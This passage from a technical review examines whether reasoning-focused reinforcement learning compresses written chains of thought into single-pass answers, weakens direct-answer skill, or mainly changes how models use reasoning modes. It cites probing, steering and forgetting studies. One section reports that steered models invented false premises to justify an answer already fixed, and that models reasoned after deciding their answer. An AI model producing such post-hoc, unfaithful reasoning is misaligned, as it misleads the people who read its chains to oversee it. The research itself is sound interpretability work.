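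The procedure was also fragile. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the training data, and training on seven-digit multiplication failed when they removed sixteen. They had to reset the optimizer after each removal because its running estimates no longer suited the new loss. They also had to delete a few extra tokens at random about 2% of the time to smooth the transition to the next stage. Removing tokens from the end of the chain instead of the beginning worked much worse. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. GPT-2 Small never learned to do eleven-digit multiplication without any chain, but with part of the chain removed it still got over 70% right at four times the speed. In theory, a fixed stack of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential work, but these failures may also reflect unstable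 training.

Ping Yu, Jing Xu and colleagues applied the same general idea in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, intuitive thinking (System 1). They trained models on the final outputs of slower, multi-step procedures, leaving out the intermediate text so that the models would respond without it. Tsilivis and colleagues count this among the studies with mixed results on more sophisticated reasoning problems.

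### Why gradual removal succeeds

The results in the answers-only column are puzzling. Stepwise internalization trained GPT-2 Small to solve nine-digit multiplication without a written chain of thought, so weights that can do this evidently exist, but training directly on more than 800,000 questions and answers did not produce them.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Their task is parity. The input is $d$ random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at $k$ hidden positions are ones. A learner who has found only some of the hidden positions does no better than chance, because the missing bits flip the answer half the time. A network partway to the solution therefore gets almost no signal that it is making progress.

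A chain that lists the running parities changes this. In the simplified one-layer network that they analyze, the output after the last input bit is

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. The solution is to set $w_j = 1$ for the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere. At first, the network only has to write the first running parity, which equals the first hidden bit, so it learns one weight. When training removes that token from the chain, the network has to write the second running parity straight away. It already has the first weight and needs only one more. Each removal adds one hidden position, and after the last one the network computes the whole parity in one pass. Tsilivis and colleagues show that this takes a number of steps and examples that grows only polynomially with $d$, while learning parity directly is computationally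 hard.

The chain can help a network learn even when the finished network doesn't need it. This supports the amortization account in one respect, because a model that has learned to write the steps may then be able to learn an ability that direct training couldn't teach it. But the proof depends on removing the steps one by one and training on the shorter chain each time. A network that stopped training after the first stage would write perfect chains, and its immediate output would still be the first hidden bit.

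Their experiments also show that a compressed skill can use a different method from the written steps. They trained small transformers to add 15 to 25 numbers in sequence modulo $n$ (keeping only the remainder after division by $n$). Training on the final result alone failed. Training with the running totals succeeded, and gradually removing those totals often worked too, sometimes even in a network with one layer. One layer can't perform 25 additions one after another, so the network must have learned a method that handles many inputs in parallel. For a given number of weights, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper.

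These shortcuts were less dependable than the chains they replaced. When Tsilivis and colleagues changed how they sampled the inputs, the models that wrote out the running totals stayed accurate, but many of the internalized models did not. In the two counters they tracked during training, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell as they removed more of the chain. If reasoning RL did turn chains into intuition, a test on familiar problems might overstate how much of the reasoning ability had transferred to single-pass answers.

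### Methods that leave a written reply

Two more recent methods seem to show that reasoning models can answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 100,000 mathematics problems, using worked examples with full thinking blocks, and then tested the models with the block empty. The training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning. *TACLer* (Lai and Nissim, 2026) does use reinforcement learning, specifically GRPO, to train a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion weights in both a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode, moving from problems the model can already solve to harder ones. In the no-thinking mode, the thinking block contains only a statement that the model can solve the problem directly.

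| No-thinking replies | Accuracy before | Tokens | Accuracy after | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu et al., Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.9% | 245 | 93.0% | 241 |
| Wu et al., Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 93.2% | 1,096 | 96.6% | 1,358 |
| Wu et al., Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 3,581 | 76.6% | 7,961 |
| TACLer, MATH-500 | 67.8% | 1,069 | 88.2% | 2,532 |
| TACLer, AIME 2024 | 14.8% | 4,689 | 39.6% | 6,056 |

Neither method produces a model that answers immediately. The replies are shorter than those in thinking mode, but on the harder tests they are much longer than the same model's no-thinking replies before training. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to implicit reasoning, but much of the reasoning seems to be written out in the replies. On AIME 2024, words such as "wait", "however" and "check" appeared about 34 times per problem after training, up from fewer than five. The AIME scores count a problem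 as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, so the 76.6% doesn't measure how often a single reply is right.

The GSM8K result is the best evidence for compression, because accuracy rose by three points with no increase in length. But 241 tokens is more than enough to write out the solution to a grade-school problem. The worked solutions in the validation set that Deng, Prasad and colleagues used for this benchmark had a median length of 59 tokens. The model could therefore have become better at writing short solutions without becoming better at answering without them.

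Lai and Nissim suggest that training both modes together has a compression effect, in which better reasoning ends up in shorter replies. They have some evidence for this. After 280 steps, a model trained only in no-thinking mode scored 84.0% on MATH-500 with replies of 2,325 tokens, while one trained in both modes scored 82.0% with 1,472. By the end of training, the TACLer model's two modes had come to write replies of similar length, about 3,000 tokens in thinking mode and 2,500 without.

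They also report that the no-thinking replies of DeepScaleR, a model trained from the same distilled DeepSeek-R1 with further RL in thinking mode only, became shorter on MATH-500 and more accurate at every level of difficulty. This is the closest of these results to compression that nobody trained for, since the RL never used the no-thinking mode. However, the replies were still written solutions, and a model that makes fewer false starts will write shorter and better ones even if it does no more computation in each pass than before.

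### Ways ordinary training could compress reasoning

Developers rarely use the bare GRPO formula for reasoning RL, and some common additions, such as a length penalty, could supply part of the missing term. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.2 for every thousand tokens. A chain of 1,000 tokens that is right 90% of the time averages 0.7. If the model can answer directly in ten tokens with 30% accuracy, its average reward for doing so is only 0.298, and training favours the chain. If its direct accuracy is already 85%, the average is 0.848, and training favours the direct answer. Once the model answers directly in training, reinforcement learning improves the direct answer itself, but the model gets this practice mainly on questions it could nearly answer directly anyway.

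The penalty might also shorten reasoning one step at a time. With the same reward, leaving out a 50-token step reduces the penalty by 0.01, which raises the expected reward whenever the omission lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that learned to skip one small step after another would roughly follow the schedule of stepwise internalization, at a pace set by its own success rate. This is probably the best argument that reasoning RL could compress chains without anyone intending it. But the argument requires some pressure toward brevity, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its training.

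A limit on response length applies similar pressure. Lai and Nissim note that in the first stage of DeepScaleR's training, the 8,000-token limit cut off more than 40% of responses, and a response that ends too soon contains no final answer to reward. The finished model's thinking-mode responses on MATH-500 averaged 3,030 tokens, down from 4,856, while accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. DAST, a method with an explicit length penalty, reduced the average to 2,428 tokens, with accuracy of 83.0%. The shorter chains still average thousands of tokens, and a model can shorten a chain by dropping repetition and needless checks, so it isn't possible to tell from the lengths alone whether any single pass now does more.

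Training on early guesses could also change a model's single-pass answers. A model may write "this is probably 408" near the start of its chain of thought and then check it. If the response succeeds, training reinforces all of it, including the guess. Since the model made the guess after writing very little, this is almost the same as training it to give the answer directly.

The strength of this signal depends on how much the guess affects the final answer. Suppose the guess is right 30% of the time, and the final answer is right in 95% of the responses that begin with a right guess and 60% of those that begin with a wrong one. Overall accuracy is then 70.5%, and in a large group of responses the average advantage is about +0.54 after a right guess and −0.23 after a wrong one, so training favours right guesses. If the written reasoning instead leads to a right final answer 95% of the time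 whatever the guess was, the average advantage is zero in both cases, and training teaches the model nothing about guessing. The signal is therefore weakest where written reasoning is most effective. GRPO's averaging over tokens weakens it further, because a three-token guess makes up less than a thousandth of a 5,000-token response. If the signal mattered in practice, correct answers should appear earlier in the written reasoning as training goes on.

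Fine-tuning after RL could also have an effect if developers train the model on answers with the reasoning removed. This supplies the missing term in full, but the answers-only models of Deng, Choi and Shieber show that it may achieve little when the reasoning is removed all at once. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-8B, removing the thinking blocks from their training examples but keeping the written solutions that followed. Accuracy went from 89.9% to 90.0% on GSM8K and from 93.2% to 91.2% on MATH-500. Those solutions still contain working, so this doesn't test training on answers alone. In another experiment, they mixed no-thinking examples into their usual training data, and even a 1% share made the replies shorter and less accurate. Because so few examples had such a large effect, they seem to have changed how much the model writes more than what it can compute.

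In the last channel, developers train new models on text that includes the output of older ones. People often post a model's answer without its reasoning, so the new model sees some questions with long solutions, some with short ones and some with only the answer. Tsilivis and colleagues found that such a mixture can replace the gradual schedule. They trained small transformers on the counter task with chains of every length from full to empty, and each example included a hint about how long the answer would be. A single model learned both to write the full chain and to answer immediately. They suggest that natural text, with its varied lengths of explanation, could have the same effect. But real training data has no such hints, and the same kind of problem may not appear at every length. Any gain would also come from the new model's training, so comparing one model before and after RL would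 miss it.

### Answers readable before the chain begins

If reasoning had become intuition, a model's answer should be present inside the network before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for these early answers in five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them reasoning models. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about the battle of Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism.

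The researchers recorded the network's internal vector at the last token before the chain of thought. They averaged these vectors separately for training questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they scored each new question by how closely its vector pointed that way. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

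The answer was easiest to read in advance on the tasks where the models least needed to reason. The AUC was above 0.98 in all five models for anachronisms and for judgments of social behavior, between 0.81 and 0.96 for the plausibility of sentences about sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles. Chains helped most on the logic puzzles. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of them right without a chain and 89.6% with one, while on anachronisms the chain made almost no difference.

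Cox and colleagues then added the direction to the network's internal vectors while the model wrote. This often flipped its answer, usually far more often than adding an unrelated direction of the same size. In some of the resulting chains, the model invented false premises to support the new answer. Since they kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, part of the effect may come from biasing those last tokens directly. On the anachronism task, they also replaced a model's chain with a misleading one, and the model changed its early answer more than half the time.

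Being able to read a model's answer before it reasons is not evidence that RL put the answer there. These models had learned from ordinary text that iPhones are recent and the Second World War is not, and they can connect those facts in a single pass. The direction may not represent an answer, since Cox and colleagues think it represents a general concept, such as implausibility, from which the answer follows.

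They argue that reasoning models can benefit from relying on early answers. Working everything out again wastes tokens when the first answer is probably right, and a model that makes a mistake partway through its reasoning may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake. Training that rewards correct answers could reinforce both habits. This would affect how much the model relies on its early answer, but it would not make that answer more accurate.

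Cox and colleagues' one test on a reasoning model goes against the simplest version of the amortization account. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUC was much lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect even there. They suggest that reasoning models make more of the decision in the chain of thought. But gpt-oss-20b also differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in size, design and training data. To attribute the difference to reasoning RL, they would need to run the same probe on a copy of the model saved before that training.

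## The view that direct-answer skill atrophies

According to the atrophy view, a model that learns to rely on written reasoning gets worse at answering without it. For example, reasoning RL might raise a model's accuracy on a set of problems from 50% to 80% when it reasons in writing, but lower it from 30% to 20% when it answers directly.

Only a comparison of the same model's direct accuracy before and after RL can show that the skill atrophied. A large gap between accuracy with and without a written chain isn't enough. If direct accuracy had stayed at 30%, the gap would still have grown from 20 points to 50, and the model would have lost nothing. A model may also never have had the skill. He and colleagues, for example, trained four-layer networks on written chains for 3,000 steps before applying RL, so a network that fails without a chain has probably never learned to answer without one.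 Direct answering is also hard to learn for some tasks, as Yu and colleagues found when they trained models to do it, so a low direct score doesn't necessarily mean that chain training destroyed the skill.

A real decline in direct-answer skill could happen in several ways. Updates that improve the written reasoning may damage direct answers as a side effect (drift). Training may provide almost no signal to repair that damage, because the model can copy its final answer from the reasoning (starvation of the learning signal). Or the model may keep the skill in its weights but stop using it in an unfamiliar format (lost access).

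### Drift

Reasoning RL never rewards a direct answer, so its objective doesn't stop an update from damaging one. To first order, an update that has no particular relation to direct answers is as likely to help them as to harm them. Over larger distances, curvature matters too. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the log-probability of the correct direct answer becomes roughly

$$\ell(\theta + \Delta) \approx \ell(\theta) + \langle \nabla_\theta \ell, \Delta \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

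where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If earlier training had tuned the weights to maximize $\ell$, the gradient would be zero and the last term could not be positive. No small change could then help, whatever its direction, and most would do harm. Suppose there is only one weight and the last term is $-2\Delta^2$. A change of 0.1 either way makes the correct answer about 2% less likely, and a change of 0.5 makes it about 39% less likely.

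A real model isn't at such a maximum. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and a model that gets 30% of problems right has plenty of room to improve. The curvature argument is more convincing for skills the model has practiced heavily, such as recalling common facts, than for competition mathematics.

Drift could also affect a more specific set of weights. When a model reaches the end of a question, it may already be computing a likely answer. If it will always write a chain of reasoning first, the weights that compute this answer may be more useful for preparing the chain's first line, and RL could gradually repurpose them. The faint early answers that Cox and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

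### The vanishing answer-token gradient

The network gives each possible next token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. When training makes the correct token $y$ more likely, the gradient with respect to its score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y.$$

A model that has just written 17 × 24 = 408 can copy the number into its final answer, so it might give 408 a probability of 0.98 (treating 408 as one token), which makes the gradient 0.02. If it had to answer directly and gave 408 a probability of 0.3, the gradient would be 0.7, or 35 times as large.

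RL also learns from wrong answers, which narrows the difference. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, the push on the correct token's score is

$$p_y(1-p_y)\,(A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Suppose 70% of responses with chains are right, while 30% of direct answers would be. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.458 in both cases, so the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1/0.458, or 2.18. The average push is about 0.043 after a chain that has reached 408, which is still about eleven times weaker than the 0.46 it would be if the model practiced answering directly.

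The remaining signal mostly trains copying, and the model gets almost no practice at computing 408 from 17 and 24. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains has the same problem, since the final answer is just as easy to copy.

A weak training signal can cause atrophy only in combination with drift, because a gradient of zero leaves the weights unchanged. Pretraining tends to correct damage to direct answers as it arises, since ordinary text contains many questions with immediate answers. During reasoning RL, the final answer provides little correction, so damage can accumulate.

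The argument doesn't apply equally to the whole chain. When the model first writes that 17 × 4 is 68, it has no earlier result to copy, so the gradient for that token can be large. Starvation is therefore more likely to weaken the model's ability to answer a whole problem in a single pass than its ability to recall single facts or do short calculations, where the case for spillover is strongest.

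### Lost skill and lost access

A model can have a skill and not use it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe a model's response in two stages, in which it first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Their strategies are ways of solving a problem in writing, such as algebra or exhaustive search, but the same division works for direct answers. If $d$ stands for answering directly, the probability that the model does so and gets the right answer $y^*$ is

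$$\pi(d \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, d).$$

Suppose a model initially answers directly half the time and is right in 40% of those cases, so 20% of its responses are correct direct answers. If, after RL, it answers directly only 1% of the time but is still right in 40% of those cases, that share falls to 0.4%, and the model has lost access to a skill it still has. If it instead keeps answering directly half the time but is right in only 25% of those cases, the share falls to 12.5%, and the model has lost skill. A count of correct direct answers in ordinary use would therefore fall more in the case where the skill is intact.

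Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of RL, training suppresses strategies that the training questions don't favour and keeps the starting model's relative preferences among the rest. For questions unlike those in training, they assume that the model's ability to carry out each strategy doesn't change. Their theory explains how a model could lose access to direct answers, but it assumes, and so can't show, that the skill survives.

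Forcing a direct answer prevents the model from reasoning in writing first, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can use whatever direct-answer skill it still has, because the forced-answer format may never have appeared in its training.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, describe a clear case of lost access, although their models answered in writing. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on a mixture of 152,000 long chains and 421,000 brief solutions from a mathematics website. The resulting model formatted its responses inconsistently and sometimes skipped its reasoning entirely. It scored 45.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on the long chains alone. After the same RL stage, the mixture model scored 87.5% and the chains-only model scored 82.0%. The share of correctly formatted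 responses rose quickly during RL and accuracy rose with it, so the low score before RL had badly understated what the model could do.

Tang and colleagues also report what they consider a case of lost skill. They trained another model on the brief solutions first and the long chains second. After RL, it scored 59.2% on 100 problems from the brief-solution data, while the model trained on the mixture scored 68.6%. They conclude that the second stage erased some of what the first had taught, and that RL couldn't restore it. But the model trained on the mixture also did better on problems that neither model had trained on, by 12.6 points on AIME 2024 and 16.5 on AIME 2025, so the nine-point gap may just mean it was a better model overall.

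### The relearning test

An experimenter can distinguish lost skill from lost access by fine-tuning the RL-trained model on a few direct answers and then testing it on other questions. Suppose direct accuracy was 40% before RL and 25% after it. If 50 examples bring it back to 39%, the skill was probably still there, because 50 examples can teach a model a format but not much mathematics. If accuracy is still 27% after 50 examples and recovers only after 20,000, the model probably had to learn the skill again.

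The model from before RL should get the same practice examples. If 50 examples raise its accuracy from 40% to 48%, and the RL-trained model reaches 39% with the same examples, the RL-trained model is still nine points behind, and its apparent recovery was partly a gain that any model would have made. The examples should also come from a different subject than the test, so that they teach only how to respond.

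Quick recovery is strong evidence of lost access but doesn't prove it. If RL has damaged a skill only slightly, the weights are still close to ones that worked, and training on a few examples may be enough to repair them. Putting the examples in the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. If accuracy recovers with examples in the prompt, the skill must still be in the model. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the skill, or the prompt may not have been enough to bring it out.

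The RL stage in Tang and colleagues' experiment is a much weaker version of this test because it used about 17,000 mathematics problems, enough to teach new skills as well as restore old ones.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning and after RL

Researchers have studied forgetting mostly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct chains of reasoning written by a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for correct answers. Both improved greatly at mathematics. On four tests that require little reasoning, average accuracy fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after fine-tuning on chains and rose to 53.2% after RL.

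Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 published models. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning often did worse outside mathematics, while most trained by RL did better. One exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, did slightly worse on the tests that require little reasoning.

Much of the loss after fine-tuning looks like lost access to what the model knows. On HaluEval, one of the four tests, a model must distinguish factual statements from made-up ones. Guessing between the two verdicts should be right about half the time, but the fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, so it must usually have failed to give a verdict that the scoring program could recognize. The starting model scored only 35.7%, also below chance. Huan and colleagues also asked for a resignation email. Fine-tuning had changed the model's ranking of 158 tokens in its response, including repeated uses of "Wait" and "Hmm",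 while RL had changed only 14.

They also compared the models' internal vectors before and after training, hoping to distinguish erased knowledge from changes that leave it intact. RL produced the smaller shift on average. On the tests that require little reasoning, however, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for fine-tuning on chains. The accuracies were still 32 points apart, so this measure can't replace a relearning test.

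None of the mathematics scores come from direct answers. The nearest substitutes are two multiple-choice tests: HEAD-QA, which uses questions from healthcare exams, and MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT (an instruction-tuned model from Google). They scored both tests by likelihood, which means comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, without having it write anything. Huan and colleagues describe their scoring less precisely.

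| Test and model | Before | After fine-tuning on chains | After mathematics RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAD-QA, Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| HEAD-QA, Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | 36.1% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| HEAD-QA, Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) | 39.2% | 34.3% | 38.7% |
| MC-TACO, Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| MC-TACO, Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | 50.0% | 66.7% | 63.5% |
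| MC-TACO, Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.4% | 68.1% |

Gemma's 8.4-point drop on MC-TACO is the best evidence here that reasoning RL can harm direct answers. But the same training barely changed Gemma's HEAD-QA score, and Qwen improved on both tests. If reasoning RL generally caused atrophy, the declines should be more consistent across models and tests.

The MC-TACO scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. The two groups tested the same base Qwen model, but the first measured 67.7% and the second 50.0%. After fine-tuning on similar data, the second group's model scored 28 points higher than the first's. Gemma's 8.4-point drop could therefore reflect a changed preference for one kind of answer rather than a weaker grasp of time.

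Cheng and colleagues also found that some scores on tests with written responses fell after RL. Qwen's score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Gemma got better at using tools and slightly worse at following instructions. These results show that RL can cause forgetting, but they don't separately measure what the models can do in a single pass.

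*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that the model's performance on other datasets began to fall rapidly once its chains of reasoning had peaked in length and started to shorten. If shorter chains meant that the model had absorbed its reasoning, its direct answers might have been improving at the same time. The experiment tracked the length and correctness of written reasoning, and those measurements can't show whether direct answers improved.

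### How much protection closeness provides

The main reply to the atrophy account is that RL doesn't change a model enough to destroy much. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with dozens of settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed, even though the RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but caused much more forgetting.

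Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on the new task,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over questions $x$. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes explained only 34–58%, depending on the measure.

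Their explanation is that RL trains on the model's own responses (on-policy training). Each update shifts probability toward successful responses that were already fairly likely, so the model tends to reach a solution close to where it started. A model trained with a simpler algorithm, only on its own correct responses, also stayed close, while one trained on right and wrong responses from other models moved further away. This suggests that the source of the responses matters more than whether wrong ones are used. When they fine-tuned a model on responses from an RL-trained model, it forgot roughly as little as the RL-trained model had.

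This is good evidence against severe drift, at least in small models after moderate training. Evaluators usually score some of the benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Winogrande, by comparing the likelihoods of listed answers, so the steady scores probably also reflect direct answers to unrelated questions. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Cheng and colleagues did observe losses, so RL doesn't always preserve old skills.

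Closeness provides much less protection for direct answers to the questions used in training. The KL divergence gives each response a weight equal to its probability under the starting model. Suppose that model answers directly on one question in a thousand and otherwise writes a chain. By the chain rule for KL divergence, changes within its direct answers contribute

$$\pi_0(d \mid x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, d)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, d)\big)$$

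to the total. If RL made its usual direct answers about 150 times less likely relative to other direct answers, the second factor would be about 5. The contribution would be 0.001 × 5, or 0.005, which is almost nothing. A model can therefore stay very close to its starting point in ordinary use while its forced answers to the same questions change completely.

Tang and colleagues did test a model without its reasoning during RL, though on predicting single tokens instead of answering problems. They used next-token reasoning, a form of RL in which the model reads part of a mathematical text, writes reasoning, and earns a reward if it correctly predicts the next token. Throughout training, they tested the model on 2,048 tokens selected for being hard to predict. Its accuracy with reasoning rose from 0.29 to 0.55. When it predicted the token in a single pass, without reasoning, its accuracy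 stayed at about 0.48.

The model thus got no worse at immediate prediction while it learned to reason first, even though the training had no KL penalty. It didn't get noticeably better either, so the result is evidence against spillover as much as against atrophy. With 2,048 tokens, the sampling error of each accuracy is about one percentage point, so a small change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The written reasoning also shrank to a few repetitive templates during training, and predicting the next token of a text is easier than solving a problem in a single pass, so a model that writes long chains of reasoning for hard problems might behave differently.

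### Competition between short and long answers

Several experiments suggest that training on short answers can interfere with long ones. Wu and colleagues, in their work on thought-free inference, found that even a 1% share of no-think examples lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on all four mathematics benchmarks. They give figures for one mixture, where accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3% on GSM8K and from 76.6% to 43.3% on AIME 2024.

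The average AIME reply also shrank from 7,961 tokens to 1,642, and losing four-fifths of the written reasoning could easily account for the lower score. Wu and colleagues suspect that the examples made the model go back to answering without reasoning. The score of 43.3% is only two problems out of 30 below what Qwen3-8B scored before any of this training, so the mixture seems mostly to have cancelled the benefit of the other training.

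*Think in Blocks* (2025) reports an accuracy loss of 23.9% after a fine-tuning stage that mixed examples with no thinking and deep thinking. The paper attributes the loss to switching between modes and leaves it for later RL to repair. Tang and colleagues' mixture of brief solutions and long chains also did badly at first and recovered during RL. This recovery suggests that the two styles conflict more in response format and length than in the underlying skill.

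Atrophy requires interference in the other direction, with training on written reasoning harming direct answers. For small training steps from the same weights, the effect of each mode on the other is symmetric, so the interference would occur in both directions. But these experiments used long fine-tuning runs, and their short examples were replies or solutions that could contain working. They are evidence of conflict between shorter and longer writing, which could occur without any change in what a model can compute in one pass.

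## The view that training changes the use of written reasoning and little else

Reinforcement learning on written reasoning could raise a model's scores without making it better at any particular calculation. Suppose a model has two ways of writing out a solution, a careful one that is right 90% of the time and a hasty one that is right 60% of the time. If it uses the careful one in 20% of its responses, its accuracy is 66%. If training raises that share to 80%, accuracy rises to 84%, although neither method has become more reliable. When the model has to answer at once, it can use neither method, so its accuracy on direct answers doesn't change.

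According to the mode-control account, training changes how a model uses written reasoning and little else. The modes include the thinking switch of a hybrid model and habits such as checking a result or trying a second method. The account's plainest prediction is that accuracy stays flat when the reasoning chain is empty and rises when the model writes one.

On this view, training mostly changes the passes that determine how the reasoning continues, and hardly changes the ones that work out a result, such as 17 × 4 = 68. At least some passes must change, because a model picks each word in a single pass and can't write "wait" more often without computing something different in some of them.

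As shown earlier, the average push on a token of probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which gives this argument some support. If the model already gives 68 a probability of 0.99, this factor is about 0.01. If it starts a check with "wait" 20% of the time, the factor is 0.16, about 16 times as large. A wrong product usually reduces the reward more than a missing check does, which narrows the difference. The argument also fails for hard calculations, where the model doesn't give any one result a high probability.

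Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, cite a finding by Meng and colleagues that fits this view. RL hardly changes a model's probabilities at most token positions but changes them a lot at a few. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for reasoning RL.) Zhu and colleagues cite experiments on Qwen models in which RL with a single training example, or even with random rewards, produced most of the usual gain. A random reward can't teach a model which products are right, so that gain must come largely from abilities the model already had. Zhu and colleagues also cite *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), whose title summarizes this view.

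### Thinking leakage

The most detailed evidence for mode control comes from Zhu and colleagues' study of thinking leakage. They ran GRPO in no-think mode on three Qwen3 models, and all three became more accurate as their replies grew longer. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.17 to 0.43 on the 90 AIME problems, still well below the 0.74 it had scored in thinking mode before this training. RL might have taught it new ways to solve the problems or brought back a way of working that the no-think setting had suppressed.

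The replies did come to look more like thinking. Qwen3-8B's average count of reflection words, such as "wait" and "alternatively", rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per reply, though in thinking mode it used 120 to 130. Zhu and colleagues also used the original model $\pi_0$ as a judge. For each reply $y$, they computed

$$\mathrm{LLR}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid p_T)}{\pi_0(y \mid p_N)},$$

where $p_T$ is the question in thinking mode and $p_N$ is the same question in no-think mode. The score is higher the more the reply resembles what the original model would write while thinking. The think win rate is the probability that a reply from the trained model scores higher than one of the original model's no-think replies. It starts at 50% by definition and reached 94% for Qwen3-8B, 86% for the 4B model and 84% for the 1.7B model. Because it only compares ranks, a small but consistent change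 can produce a high win rate. The 94% doesn't mean that the model had gone 94% of the way to thinking mode.

The activation shift measures how far the model's internal vectors moved. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same text in both modes and recorded the difference between its average internal vectors, $\mathbf v$. They then measured the change that training had made to the no-think vectors on that text, $\boldsymbol\delta$, and computed

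$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol\delta, \mathbf v\rangle}{\|\mathbf v\|^2}.$$

A value of 0 means no movement toward thinking mode, and a value of 1 means movement as large as the whole difference between the modes. Qwen3-8B reached 0.56. A two-dimensional example with the same value is $\mathbf v = (2, 0)$ and $\boldsymbol\delta = (1.12, 1.16)$. The first number in $\boldsymbol\delta$ is 56% of the way to thinking mode, and the second represents movement in unrelated directions, which Zhu and colleagues found to be about as large (0.58 of the length of $\mathbf v$). Training therefore also changed something besides the mode, which can't be identified from this measure.

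### Tests of what causes the gain

A model could look more like it does when it reasons in writing, yet its higher accuracy could still come from something new. Zhu and colleagues tested this possibility by intervening on the model in several ways.

They first exaggerated whatever the RL training did by running the model with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta W$ is the change made by RL, and $c$ is above 1. With $c = 3$, accuracy in no-think mode rose to 0.72, close to the 0.74 of thinking mode, and replies grew to about 19,000 tokens. About half of these replies contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the block was already closed. The original model had never written this marker in 1,260 no-think replies. The marker appeared about 91% of the way through the reply, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode.

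No value of $c$ raised accuracy above the thinking-mode score, as one would expect if RL had only recovered an existing ability. But large values also damage the model, which could hide a new ability. At $c = 5$, only a third of the replies finished within the limit of 32,768 tokens, and accuracy fell to 0.42. Zhu and colleagues also tried the different values of $c$ on the same 90 problems, so the 0.72 is probably slightly too high.

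Next, they swapped part of the internal vectors between the original and trained models. At each layer, they picked eight directions that separate the original model's thinking and no-think modes. While one model generated a reply, they ran the other on the same tokens and replaced the generating model's components along those directions with the other model's. As a control, they did the same with the eight directions along which the vectors vary most.

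| Qwen3-8B in no-think mode | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.189 | 2,700 | 1.6 |
| RL-trained model | 0.411 | 7,000 | 13.0 |
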